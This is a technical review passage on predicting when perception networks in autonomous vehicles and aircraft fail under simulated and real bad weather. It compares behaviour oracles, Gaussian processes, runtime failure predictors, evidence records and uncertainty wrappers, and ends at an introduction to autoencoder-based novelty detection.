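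Coverage can be misleading for dark images. Lowering brightness or contrast weakens the signals in the network, so fewer units become active, and the network also makes more mistakes. The correlation between coverage and correct results was above 0.5. A tool that tries to increase coverage will therefore tend to choose brighter images, which are easier for the network.

Langford tested the original networks with conditions from Enki, DeepTest and random sampling. Under Enki's raindrops, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17 percentage points lower than under DeepTest's, and recall on KITTI was 7 points lower. Subtracting the published differences also gives a rough comparison of DeepTest with random sampling, provided that both comparisons used the same Enki runs:

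| Condition | Extra loss of accuracy under DeepTest, CIFAR-10 | Extra loss of recall under DeepTest, KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 2.5 points | −3.4 points |
| Contrast | 3.8 points | −5.0 points |
| Raindrop | 1.0 point | −0.2 points |
| All together | 0.3 points | 3.9 points |

A negative number means that the random conditions were harder for the network. On KITTI, choosing conditions by coverage was worse than choosing them at random for brightness and contrast, and made no real difference for raindrops. That fits an empirical study by Ma and co-workers, which Langford and colleagues cite as finding that selection by neuron coverage is sometimes worse than random selection. Coverage helped slightly on CIFAR-10, but nobody could have predicted from the coverage figures where it would help.

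Enki records coverage, a score for each type of object, and the full pattern of active and inactive units. It searches for variety in these measures, not for higher values. The pattern may carry too much weight because it has one entry per unit. If two raindrops leave 100 units in different states, those units alone produce a distance of 10, while the score for one type of object alone can produce at most 1. Enlil's example specification avoids this imbalance by using only precision and recall.

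### Training the behaviour oracle

The search gives Enlil an archive of contexts for each behaviour category. To make a training example, Enlil picks a context, applies it to a random clear photograph and labels the result with the context's parameter values and behaviour category. Enlil can apply the same context to thousands of photographs, so a few hundred contexts provide a large training set.

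The behaviour oracle is a neural network with four parts, which work in sequence:

1. The first part separates the interference, such as a raindrop, from the rest of the image.
2. The second reduces the interference to a short list of features. It uses ResNet, a standard design for image networks.
3. The third estimates the parameter values from these features, for example a raindrop's position and radius. This estimate is the perceived context.
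4. The fourth receives the perceived context and gives a probability for each behaviour category.

Enlil first trains the fourth and last part of the chain alone to assign contexts to categories, by reducing the cross-entropy. For one example, the cross-entropy is −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the network gave to the correct category. It is 0.22 when *q* is 0.8 and 2.30 when *q* is 0.1, so it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Enlil then freezes this part and trains the whole network to estimate the parameter values from images, by reducing the average squared error.

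Langford chose this order so that the categories would not directly influence which features the network extracts. If Enlil trained everything at once on the categories, the network could use any detail of the photographs that happened to accompany failure. With two stages, it has to learn what the rain looks like. Developers can also inspect the perceived context, so if the oracle reports "compromised" and places a raindrop in a corner where there is none, they know which part went wrong.

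The oracle grades the weather and not the difficulty of the scene, because an image affects the category only through the estimated parameters. The oracle gives an empty road and a cyclist in dark clothing the same category if the estimated rain is the same.

Small errors in the perceived context matter most near the border between two categories. If dust becomes "compromised" at a density of 0.60, reading 0.62 as 0.58 changes the rover's response from stopping to slowing down, while reading 0.30 as 0.20 may change nothing. The second training stage penalises the larger error 6.25 times as much, because it squares the difference and ignores the border.

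The seed creates a smaller difficulty. A density estimate of 0.41 is nearly right when the answer is 0.40, but seeds 40 and 41 produce unrelated patterns of streaks. The oracle has one output for every context parameter, so it presumably has one for the seed, and training that output to get close to the right number teaches the network nothing useful about rain. Developers could leave the seed out of the labels and still use it to vary the images.

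Dust has only two parameters, so Langford and colleagues can plot the rover's archive of dust clouds against recall, with the three behaviour categories in different colours. Flares have seven parameters and can't be plotted as simply, so developers have to rely more on the search.

### Adding weather with hand-written programs

Everything the oracle learns depends on *T*, the program that adds the weather. The simplest programs change every pixel in the same way. At their extremes, Langford's brightness control turns the image black and the contrast control turns it uniform grey. Both are exact and need no pictures of real darkness. But a dimmed photograph of midday is a crude substitute for night, because it still has midday shadows and cars with their headlights off.

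Fog requires a little physics. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes how the makers of Foggy Cityscapes added even fog to clear street photographs with the Koschmieder model. In its usual form, the model is

*I* = *J*·*t* + *A*·(1 − *t*), where *t* = e^(−β*d*).

*J* is the brightness of a point in clear air, and *I* is its brightness in fog. *A* is the brightness of the fog itself, *d* is the distance from the camera, and β sets the fog's thickness. *t* is the share of light from the point that reaches the camera.

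If β is 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to visibility of about 100 metres, *t* is 0.55 at 20 metres and 0.17 at 60 metres. A worker's jacket that differs from the wall behind it by 40 steps of brightness in clear air would differ by 22 steps at 20 metres and about 7 at 60 metres. Fog therefore hides distant people first, and reproducing this requires the distance to everything in the image. KITTI's recording car carried a laser scanner that measures distance, but Langford refers only to the camera images in the detection experiments. The fog in those experiments has parameters for density and intensity, and it may not thicken correctly with distance.

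Raindrops on a lens bend light, so Langford simulated them with ray tracing, which follows the paths of light through a scene. The simulated drops are circular and stay still. Real drops can run down the lens in streaks, depending on wind and the curve of the glass. They also catch light from outside the camera's view, which a program working from a photograph cannot recover. More detailed models of rain exist but take too long to compute for the thousands of images that training requires.

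Real bad weather also lowers contrast and shifts background colours. *When Color-Space Decoupling Meets Diffusion for Adverse-Weather Image Restoration* (2025) criticises earlier collections of artificial weather for leaving out these effects. Its own collection, DriveWeather, covers dense fog, rain with fog, overcast skies, rain streaks, puddles, droplets and glare, each at five levels of density. A particle system, which simulates many small moving objects, draws the rain streaks, and the puddles have reflections. For an overcast day, the program finds the sky, makes it grey and reduces the colour in the whole scene.

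DriveWeather contains 29,750 pairs of clear and altered driving images, which developers can use to measure how much a condition reduces recall. Its makers checked the pairs by hand and removed those that did not line up. The collection is limited for training a behaviour oracle because seven conditions at five levels give only 35 combinations. By contrast, Enlil's archives held between 300 and 1,200 contexts of a single condition. Enlil's search also needs a program that can produce a density between levels 3 and 4 when the border between two categories lies there. The rendering programs would therefore be more useful for training an oracle than the finished images.

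Researchers still commonly simulate weather with hand-written rules. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) tests detectors on KITTI-C, a version of KITTI with artificial fog, rain and strong sunlight. All the detectors performed worse in these conditions, though those that combine a camera with a laser scanner did slightly better than those with one kind of sensor.

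### Weather from generative models

A generative model learns from examples how to produce images, so programmers don't have to write a formula for snow. DeepRoad, another testing tool, uses generative adversarial networks. One network turns images of clear streets into snowy ones, while a second is trained to distinguish the results from real photographs of snow. Training them against each other improves both. Such a model can learn effects that a programmer might forget, such as slush at the roadside or snow on parked cars.

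The drawback is that it needs many real snow pictures, and collections of real bad-weather images are still small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* gives the example of Foggy Driving, which has 101 images, and also mentions DAWN, a set of real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. A model trained on 101 foggy images would probably copy the particular fog in them and might also copy the streets.

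Diffusion models, a newer kind of generative model, learn to turn random noise into an image in many small steps. Large ones can change a photograph according to a written instruction. These models have already learned from huge general collections, so developers may need few or no snow pictures of their own. Both 2025 works on image restoration instead use diffusion to remove bad weather from the input before further processing. That could help a detector directly, but it would also change what the behaviour model has to predict. If the rover cleaned its images first, the developers would have to run Enlil's tests on the cleaning program and the detector together.

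Generated weather is hard for Enlil to use, however realistic it looks. Enlil's search has to make rain slightly denser or move a drop a little to the left, and a generative model prompted with "heavy rain" has no reliable scale for such small changes. Developers could search the model's internal numbers instead, but they couldn't interpret a perceived context made of those numbers.

A generative model can also make the boxes marked on the original photographs wrong. A hand-written program leaves every object where it was, but a generative model redraws the picture and may shift a cyclist or replace the cyclist with snow. The evaluation would then count a miss for somebody who is no longer in the image, making the condition seem more harmful than it is. Checking the pictures by hand would catch such errors but would take away much of the saving.

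| Method | Control | Realism | Real examples of the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness or contrast adjustment | Exact, with one number | Low | None |
| Hand-written fog, rain or flare | Exact, with several numbers | Depends on which effects the program includes | None, but fog needs distances |
| Generative adversarial network | Slight, and set by the examples | Can include side effects of the weather | Many |
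| Large diffusion model with written instructions | Approximate | Can be high, but objects may change | Few or none from the developers |

Hand-written programs currently suit the search better. Generated images could still be used for a separate test of the finished oracle, because testing needs far fewer images than training and people could check each one.

### Conditions without a simulation

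Langford concedes that the method can't explore a condition nobody has simulated. Without a program that draws snow, Enki can't test a detector in snow, and Enlil can't train an oracle to recognise it. Adding a condition means writing a program for it, running a new search and retraining the oracle.

The search can, however, find combinations that nobody had considered, provided the developers put the conditions into the same operating specification. A moderate raindrop and a moderate loss of brightness may each be harmless alone but hide a pedestrian when combined. Enki's combined experiments searched six parameters covering brightness, contrast and raindrops. An oracle trained separately on rain and on flare has no examples of low sun during a shower, and combining Langford's specifications for the two would mean searching 11 parameters.

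Langford suggests using simulated contexts to plan real tests, even when they look too crude for training. For example, developers can put real water on the lens where the search found the most troublesome drops, then take new photographs.

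## How accurately do trained behaviour models predict failure?

Published accuracy figures for behaviour oracles come from three kinds of test. In the easiest, only the individual images are new. In the second, the condition is new to the detector but not to the oracle, as when a detector trained on clear-weather photographs is tested in simulated rain and the oracle was trained on thousands of rainy images. Accurate predictions in that test give no reason to expect the same accuracy in snow, which the oracle was not trained on. The hardest kind tests a condition, such as snow, that is new to both the detector and the oracle.

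### Enlil's oracles on street photographs

Langford tested Enlil on KITTI and Waymo photographs with simulated fog, lens flares, raindrops on the lens and falling rain. The detectors used RetinaNet, a standard object detection design. In clear weather, the Waymo detector found 91% of pedestrians and cyclists, while the KITTI detector found 70%.

For each collection and condition, Langford trained some oracles on 300, 600 or 1,200 contexts from Enlil and others on the same numbers of random contexts. Only Enlil's sets were balanced across the three behaviour categories. Every oracle classified separate test images with random weather added.

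The next table gives the results for 1,200 contexts. The first three percentage columns show the share of test cases in each category that Enlil's oracle classified correctly. The mean gives the categories equal weight, so an oracle that always predicts "expected successful detection" scores 33%.

| Images | Condition | Object misdetection | Pedestrian misdetection | Successful detection | Mean, Enlil | Mean, random contexts |
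|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Fog | 98.5% | 90.1% | 76.4% | 88.3% | 63.4% |
| KITTI | Lens flare | 85.0% | 75.3% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 70.0% |
| KITTI | Raindrop | 89.3% | 79.2% | 88.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% |
| KITTI | Rainfall | 89.7% | 73.3% | 27.3% | 63.4% | 57.6% |
| Waymo | Fog | 97.8% | 81.1% | 76.4% | 85.1% | 79.8% |
| Waymo | Lens flare | 80.4% | 40.3% | 80.3% | 67.0% | 51.4% |
| Waymo | Raindrop | 77.0% | 52.8% | 88.4% | 72.8% | 63.3% |
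| Waymo | Rainfall | 82.1% | 60.7% | 36.0% | 59.6% | 49.4% |

Enlil's oracles have the higher mean in every row, by between 5 and 25 points. The largest lead is for fog on KITTI, where only about 46 of the 1,200 random contexts led to "expected pedestrian misdetection". The oracle trained on the random contexts recognised none of the test cases in that category, while Enlil's oracle, which had 400 examples of it, recognised 90%.

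The search helped most when training sets were small. In seven of the eight rows, an oracle trained on 300 of Enlil's contexts had a higher mean than one trained on 1,200 random contexts. The exception was Waymo raindrops, where the mean was 60.0% with Enlil's contexts and 63.3% with random ones.

With 300 contexts of Waymo fog, both oracles scored 82.1%, so the search made no difference. Random fog was already fairly balanced, with a ratio of 4:2:1, so Enlil had less imbalance to correct.

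These results don't separate the effect of Enlil's balance between categories from the effect of its variety within them. Langford could have drawn about 15,000 random contexts of KITTI fog, kept 400 from each category, and trained an oracle on that set to test whether novelty search adds anything beyond balance. Giving the rare categories more weight during training would have been an easier check.

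### False warnings in harmless rain

The oracles' main weakness is rainfall, where they often predict failures that do not occur. When the rain was harmless, the KITTI oracle correctly predicted no failure in only 27% of cases and the Waymo oracle in 36%. Increasing the number of contexts from 300 to 1,200 raised the KITTI mean only from 63.1% to 63.4%.

Langford doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that only about one in 21 random rainfalls was harmless to the KITTI detector. If those cases are all at the lightest end of the range, a small error in the estimated density is enough to misclassify them.

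The scores for the two failure categories can understate how well an oracle warns of failure, because one that confuses "expected object misdetection" with "expected pedestrian misdetection" still warns the vehicle. On Waymo flares, the oracle misclassified 60% of pedestrian misdetections, but the published scores don't separate the cases that received the other warning from those that received none. In harmless weather, every error is a false warning. The false-warning rate ranged from 12% for raindrops to 73% for KITTI rainfall.

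Weighting the categories equally also affects the comparison. Random Waymo flares are mostly harmless, and if the scores are weighted by the flares' 1:8:50 ratio, Enlil's oracle is about 75% accurate and the randomly trained one about 85%. An oracle that never warned would also reach 85%, and the randomly trained oracle was almost as bad, since it recognised only 4% of pedestrian misdetections. The mean over categories is more informative here, although it doesn't measure how often a vehicle would receive a correct prediction on the road.

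All these tests used kinds of weather that the oracle had been trained on but the detector had not. The test contexts came from the same parameter ranges as the oracle's training contexts, and the same programs drew them onto the photographs. Langford reports no test of a rain oracle in fog, and the only example without simulated weather was a demonstration on two photographs with real raindrops.

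### A Gaussian process for a taxiing aircraft

Enlil's oracle predicts a category for a weather condition, but a behaviour model can also predict the size of the component's error on a single image. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2019), in *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*, built such a model for an unmanned aircraft that taxies along a runway. A camera on the wing points towards the nose, and a neural network estimates from each image how far the nose wheel is from the centre line. The experiment used a flight simulator, which provided the true distance, so the researchers could calculate the network's error for every image.

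The behaviour model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points. Each point is a short list of features that the network extracted from an image, and the value is the network's error on that image. The model outputs a mean, which is the most likely error, and a standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with a single known image. If the network's error on it was ε, the prediction for a new image at distance *d* is

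mean = *k*·ε and standard deviation = *s*·√(1 − *k*²), where *k* = exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²).

Here *s* is the uncertainty before the model has any data, and ℓ is the distance over which images count as similar. Suppose ε is 0.8 metres and *s* is 1 metre. For a new image with identical features, the model predicts an error of 0.8 metres with no uncertainty. At a distance of ℓ, it predicts 0.49 metres with a standard deviation of 0.80 metres. At 3ℓ, it predicts 0.01 metres with a standard deviation of almost exactly 1 metre. Far from all known images, the model therefore predicts an error close to zero, and only the large standard deviation indicates that the prediction is useless.

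The network had learned from images of clear weather at noon. Asaadi and colleagues then ran it on 5,600 images from clear and overcast noons, and trained the Gaussian process on 600 of them. They tested the Gaussian process in four conditions:

| Test condition | New to the network? | New to the Gaussian process? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, noon | No | No | 68% of errors within one standard deviation and 91% within two, for both noon conditions together |
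| Overcast, noon | Yes | No | Included in the result above |
| Fog, noon | Yes | Yes | Greater uncertainty, with no accuracy figure |
| Clear, 6 p.m. | Yes | Yes | Greater uncertainty, with no accuracy figure |

If the predictions were perfectly calibrated, 68% of errors would lie within one standard deviation and 95% within two. The Gaussian process came close, although 9% of errors fell outside two standard deviations instead of 5%. These percentages only test whether the stated uncertainty is right on average. A model that gave every image the same mean and a suitable standard deviation could also reach 68%, even though it couldn't distinguish good images from bad ones.

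The predictions could be inaccurate even in familiar weather. On one run along the runway at noon on a clear day, the uncertainty was large for about the first 350 images, and some errors were more than two standard deviations from the prediction. The researchers suspect that their 600 training images included too few of that kind of scene.

The Gaussian process could predict the network's errors under an overcast sky because its training data included errors measured in that condition. Only the network had not been trained on overcast images, which limits what the study shows about unseen conditions. The approach is still useful because measuring 600 errors takes much less work than retraining a network with more than two million parameters, but someone must first find the condition and obtain the true distances in it. The study also gives no separate result for overcast images, so the clear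 ones may account for much of the good calibration.

In fog and in the evening, the Gaussian process had no measured errors to learn from. It correctly became less certain, and Asaadi and colleagues conclude that neither the network nor the Gaussian process can be trusted in those conditions. A novelty detector gives the same kind of warning. The study doesn't report how large the network's errors were in fog, so we can't tell whether the warning was needed. The warning also depends on features from the network being checked, so if the network extracts similar features from a foggy image and a clear one, the Gaussian process will be confident in fog too.

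### The two-metre limit

The same researchers also studied whether the aircraft's nose wheel is within two metres of the centre line, which is closer to what an operator needs to know. The accuracy of the network's distance estimate isn't enough to answer this, because the aircraft can drift too far even when the estimate is correct, and a one-metre error doesn't always mean that the aircraft is outside the limit. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) therefore models the aircraft's movement as well as the camera image.

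The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which represents uncertain quantities and how each depends on others over time. It divides the aircraft's true position into nine intervals, seven of them inside the limit, and gives each a probability. It updates these probabilities using the previous position, the neural network's previous estimates of position and heading, and the present image. A separate check can mark the image as unlike the training data, in which case the model no longer treats it as good evidence of the position. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the system treats the limit as broken. The model can also predict about two seconds ahead in steps of a third of a second.

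The model interprets the image with 280 decision trees, each of which sorts images by a series of simple tests. The trees learned from runway images with known positions, so the model partly measures position itself, whereas the Gaussian process only predicts the perception component's error. When the model's result differs from the perception component's, the model can be correct because its trees interpret the image more accurately.

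The researchers compared the model's judgements with those from the neural network's estimate alone, for two versions of the neural network:

| Neural network trained in | Tested in | Violations found by network | Violations found by model | False warnings from network | False warnings from model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 15% | 0% |
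| Clear and overcast afternoons | Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Clear and overcast afternoons | Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 13% | 0% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 0% | 20% |
| Clear mornings and afternoons | Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 0% | 2% |

The fourth row shows results under an overcast sky, which was missing from the neural network's training data. The network found only 1% of the violations because it placed the aircraft inside the limit almost every time, even when it was outside. The Bayesian model found 99% of the violations but gave false warnings in a fifth of the safe cases.

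Asaadi and colleagues don't give the number of test images, so the perfect scores are hard to interpret. If a test contained 30 violations and the model found all of them, its true detection rate could be as low as about 90%.

It is also doubtful how new the test conditions were. The researchers state that they trained neither the neural networks nor the Bayesian models on them. But their "clear morning" runs from 7:30 a.m. to noon in steps of 15 and 30 minutes, so clear weather at 11:45 a.m. is at most 15 minutes from a time in the second neural network's training data. For the Bayesian models they used about 37,000 images from the neural networks' training conditions, but they do not make clear whether each version had its own share. If both versions used all the images, their training data already included clear mornings and overcast afternoons, and only the overcast morning was a new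 combination. Even if all the test conditions were new, they covered only mild changes of light, with no fog or darkness.

### Measured errors outside a simulator

A simulator supplies the right answer with every image, but for real images, a person has to label the objects or another sensor has to measure them. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) used another sensor on a small drone that flew through a forest. The drone estimated distances with a single camera and used them to judge which of 78 possible paths were free of trees. During data collection, it also carried a pair of cameras that measured distance more reliably. The performance score was the share of paths on which the two methods agreed.

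The behaviour model was a neural network that learned to predict failure from the images and the motion between them. Like the rover's oracle, it used only the component's input. The researchers collected 60,000 images in summer and winter and kept 10,000 for testing. They assigned whole sequences to either training or testing, because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical and a random split would have put near-copies of test images in the training set.

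The researchers then discarded the images with the highest predicted risk. The average distance error on the remaining images was lower than when they discarded images according to the distance system's own uncertainty. In flight, a high risk score triggered three seconds of evasive movement, and the drone flew more than 1,000 metres on average without crashing. That distance depends on the evasive movements as well as the predictions.

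The behaviour model was tested on new sequences, but from the same season and type of forest as its training data. The main distance system calculates distances from geometry and doesn't learn from a training set, so novelty has no clear meaning for it. During flight, the behaviour model did flag open ground, which Daftry and colleagues describe as previously unseen. But the drone had no reference measurements on those flights, so it is unknown whether its distances were wrong there.

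### When both models move to another dataset

*Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) tested a behaviour model on images from a source that neither the model nor the detector had learned from. The paper measures the detector's performance by mean average precision (mAP), which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1. A frame counts as a failure if the detector's mAP on it is below a threshold. The behaviour model uses signals from the detector's last image-processing layer, so unlike the rover's oracle, it needs the detector to run first.

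The researchers trained detectors and predictors on either KITTI or BDD100K and tested them on both. The table shows AUROC, a common score for such predictors. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk than a randomly chosen good frame, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| Both trained on | Tested on | AUROC, smaller detector | AUROC, larger detector | Failures found, larger detector |
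|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.902 | 0.846 | 66.0% |
| KITTI | BDD100K | 0.856 | 0.825 | 78.7% |
| BDD100K | BDD100K | 0.820 | 0.795 | 52.4% |
| BDD100K | KITTI | 0.696 | 0.587 | 81.4% |

In the second and fourth rows, the images were new to both models. The detectors did much worse on them, and the larger one's mAP fell by about half in each direction. The predictors trained on KITTI lost little accuracy, but those trained on BDD100K lost much more and were not much better than guessing with the larger detector. BDD100K includes night and rain, which may make its failures easy to pick out even for a predictor trained only on KITTI. KITTI is more uniform, so the predictor has to separate good frames from bad ones that look similar.

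Rahman and colleagues point out that the predictors found a larger share of failures on the unfamiliar dataset. By itself this is weak evidence, because a predictor that warns all the time finds every failure. AUROC limits how selective the warnings can be. If the trade-off between failures found and false alarms follows its usual curve, then

false-alarm rate ≥ 1 + share of failures found − 2 × AUROC.

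For the last row this gives 1 + 0.814 − 1.174 = 0.64, so the predictor found 81% of failures but must also have raised false alarms on at least 64% of the good frames.

Scores for single frames are hard to predict because they can jump when one car leaves the picture. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (2020) instead predicts mAP over a sliding window of images, to avoid needless alarms. It divides the range of mAP into equal bands and predicts which band the window will fall in, much as the rover's oracle predicts a behaviour category.

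### Predictors of 2026

Recent predictors are mostly built for the simpler task of predicting whether the detector has missed at least one object in the frame. *LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) combines signals from several layers of the detector, with a learned weight for each layer. In tests with two detectors on KITTI and BDD100K, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91 and was higher than that of three earlier methods in all four combinations of detector and dataset.

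A higher AUROC didn't always mean fewer overlooked failures. With one detector on KITTI, the new method overlooked 21% of the failures at its chosen threshold, while a method that used only the last layer overlooked 6%. The combination with the lowest AUROC overlooked the fewest, 3%. By the formula above, its predictor must have raised an alarm on at least 54% of the frames without a miss.

Keser and Knoll suggest that some false alarms on KITTI reveal objects missing from the labels, such as distant cars. In their examples, however, the detector had found the unlabelled objects, so the alarms were still false. The test images came from the same collections as the training images, so the conditions were not new to either model.

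*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) uses successive laser scans to predict whether a detector will miss a road user in the 50-metre corridor in front of the car. The idea is that a miss often develops gradually, for example as a van hides more and more of a cyclist. Using four successive scans raised AUROC from 0.686 to 0.704. Predictions 1.5 seconds ahead were almost as good as predictions for the present, although this may be partly because some misses last that long.

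The gain is real but small. At the setting that caught 95% of the failures, the predictor also raised false alarms on 76% of the frames without failures. The test set has 918 failures among 6,019 frames, so only about 18% of the alarms would be correct, compared with 15% for random alarms. The test scenes were new, but they came from the same driving dataset as the training scenes. Yatbaz and colleagues present the method as a lightweight extra signal, not as a standalone safety mechanism.

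*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) comes closer to a test in new weather. Its predictor compares the internal signals of YOLOv8, an object detector, with those of DINO, a general image network trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images. The predictor is trained to match the two sets of signals when the detector finds everyone in the picture, so a mismatch indicates that the detector has probably missed somebody.

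The predictor filters images, using a threshold that rejects about 5% of the safe ones. On COCO, a large collection of ordinary photographs, the detector found 64.3% of the people in all images and 84.5% of the people in the images that the filter accepted. Part of this gain may come from rejecting images of crowds, because one missed person makes an image unsafe and the detector is more likely to miss someone when there are many people.

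The researchers then applied the same filter to a set of rain, snow and fog images that neither the predictor nor the detector was trained on. COCO may contain some bad weather, and DINO's training data almost certainly does, so the conditions may not have been entirely new. Recall on the accepted images was 71.4%, compared with 67.3% to 68.3% when three novelty detectors were used as filters. The predictor's lead over the same three was 19 points on ordinary photographs, so most of its advantage disappeared in bad weather. On sketches, two of the three novelty detectors did better than the predictor.

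*Semantic Prism* (2026) reports stronger results in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, but for a different task. Its network assigns every pixel to a class such as road or person, and a separate readout estimates the risk that each pixel is wrong. The network was trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and the researchers applied it and the readout unchanged to 406 images of bad weather and night. The readout's AUROC was 0.908, compared with 0.890 for a simpler score based on the network's confidence in the same predictions. Many of the remaining errors lay along the edges of objects, where mistakes are likely in any weather, so ranking pixels may be easier than deciding whether a whole frame contains a missed pedestrian. The network also made some errors with high confidence that the readout rated as low risk.

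## Can weather data, novelty detection or the component's own confidence predict failure instead?

Training a behaviour oracle requires a program that simulates the weather, thousands of test runs and a second neural network. Simpler methods avoid most of this work. A vehicle can look up how the component has performed in the current weather, check whether the camera image resembles the training images, or use the component's own confidence.

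### A record for each kind of weather

*CUBICS* keeps a record of the component's successes and failures in each situation, such as fog at night. To use this record, the vehicle has to know the weather and time of day, but it doesn't need to analyse the camera image. The record can come from labelled test images or from shadow mode, in which the component runs on a real vehicle without controlling it.

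From *r* successes and *s* failures, the method calculates a belief *b* that the component will succeed, a disbelief *d* and an uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1:

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + *W*), *u* = *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*).

*W* is the weight of the prior, the assumption made before any evidence comes in, and is 2 here. The expected success rate is

*E* = *b* + *a*·*u*,

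where *a* is the assumed success rate, normally 0.5.

The test images contain one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. With *r* = 0 and *s* = 1, belief is 0, disbelief is 1/3 and uncertainty is 2/3, so the expected success rate is 0 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3, or 33%. Dividing detections by trucks would give a recall of 0%, which is far too definite for one truck. But the 33% comes entirely from the prior of 0.5. With a prior of 0.9, the expected success rate would be 60%, and with a prior of 0.1 it would be 7%.

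With no trucks, uncertainty is 1 and the expected success rate is the one the developers assumed. The method can therefore show that there is no evidence about a condition, but it can't predict performance there, whereas Enlil's oracle at least has simulated evidence.

*CUBICS* tests how much the prior, *a*, affects the expected success rate. For the 22 people in foggy twilight, raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.9 increases the rate from 21.7% to 28.3%. The text describes this as a change of "roughly 3%", which fits a move from the neutral prior of 0.5 to either extreme, but the paper's table shows a difference of 6.7 percentage points across the full range. For the 4,242 people in clear daytime scenes, the same increase in *a* changes the rate by only 0.04 percentage points.

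### When the vehicle misjudges the weather

A vehicle's estimate of the weather may be uncertain, so *CUBICS* divides each new result among the possible situations by probability. If the estimated chance of rain is 80% and the detector misses a person, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

This is reasonable for a single observation, but it can distort the record of a rare condition. If the vehicle always assigns a 1% chance to foggy twilight on clear days, it distorts the record for fog as much as mislabelling the weather in 1% of the clear images would.

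The published tests don't show how well this weighting works. In a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 trials, the estimates approached the true failure rates, but the program was always given the current situation, so it never had to divide a result among several situations.

A separate test moved up to half of the clear-day evidence into the records for snowy nights and foggy dawns. Under the formula in *CUBICS*, uncertainty falls whenever a record grows, so such mistakes make the estimates falsely precise. *CUBICS* concludes the opposite, that uncertainty rises as the wrong evidence comes in. Adding 1% of the people from the clear-day record to the foggy record lowers the uncertainty *u* from 0.083 to 0.030. Adding half of them lowers it to below 0.001 and raises the expected success rate to about 65%, so the vehicle would treat its detector as equally reliable in fog and sunshine,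 with almost no uncertainty.

Even when the weather data are correct, every image from a clear day gets the same prediction, although the detector finds some people and misses others. The method also assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays constant, so it gives old results as much weight as new ones. If somebody scratches the lens, years of good results will outweigh the first bad ones.

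### Uncertainty wrappers

A fixed grid of situations splits the evidence even where a condition doesn't affect the component. An uncertainty wrapper instead uses a decision tree to choose the divisions. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, describe such a wrapper for a network that classifies German traffic signs. The wrapper estimates the probability that the network gives the wrong type of sign.

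The tree sorts the images by conditions such as rain and fog into groups with similar error rates. Developers can read the tree and check that its divisions make sense, which is hard to do with a neural network. For each group, the wrapper gives an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence. If the network gets 10 of 1,000 images in a group wrong, for example, the observed error rate is 1% and the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 1.7%. With one error in 100 images, the observed rate is the same but the limit is about 4.7%. The wrapper therefore gives a higher limit when there is less evidence, without needing an assumed success rate.

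A second part of the wrapper estimates the probability that the vehicle is outside the conditions the network was built for. It can check whether the GPS position is inside Germany, or measure how closely current conditions resemble those during development.

The traffic-sign study avoids a weakness of Enlil's random samples, in which heavy rain is as common as light rain. Groß and colleagues added nine kinds of interference to the photographs, including darkness, haze, dirt and a steamed-up lens. For calibration and testing, they chose combinations from 2.7 million realistic settings, based on German weather records and street locations. The error rates therefore apply to conditions that approximate real driving, although the rain and dirt are still artificial.

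They also extended the wrapper to a series of images of the same sign. Errors on these images may not be independent, because all the images may show the sign through the same fog. Multiplying the chances of error, which would turn a 10% chance on each of three images into 0.1%, could therefore give too low a figure. The extended wrapper instead uses how often the network gave the same answer, how many different answers it gave, how many images there were and how certain the earlier estimates were. The researchers report that combining images improved both the classification and the estimates of uncertainty.

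Decision trees have abrupt boundaries, so a tiny increase in rain can move an image into another group and sharply change its uncertainty estimate. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) addresses this problem and reports a 2021 comparison in which Jöckel and Kläs found wrappers more useful than groups of neural networks, especially when training data were limited. Since both researchers had helped develop wrappers, an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

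Weather can also be one input among several. In *Can I do it?*, Sijs, Hernandez-Corbato and colleagues (2024) describe RobustSENSE, a method for automated vehicles that combines environmental conditions with information about each component in a Bayesian network. They criticise the method for fixing the vehicle's task and the arrangement of its components at design time.

### Novelty detection with SelfOracle

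A novelty detector needs neither weather data nor examples of failure. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) presents SelfOracle, which learns what ordinary driving looks like and raises an alarm when the camera image differs too much from that.

It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Because the autoencoder was trained only on ordinary images, it should reconstruct those well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels in the original and the reconstruction.

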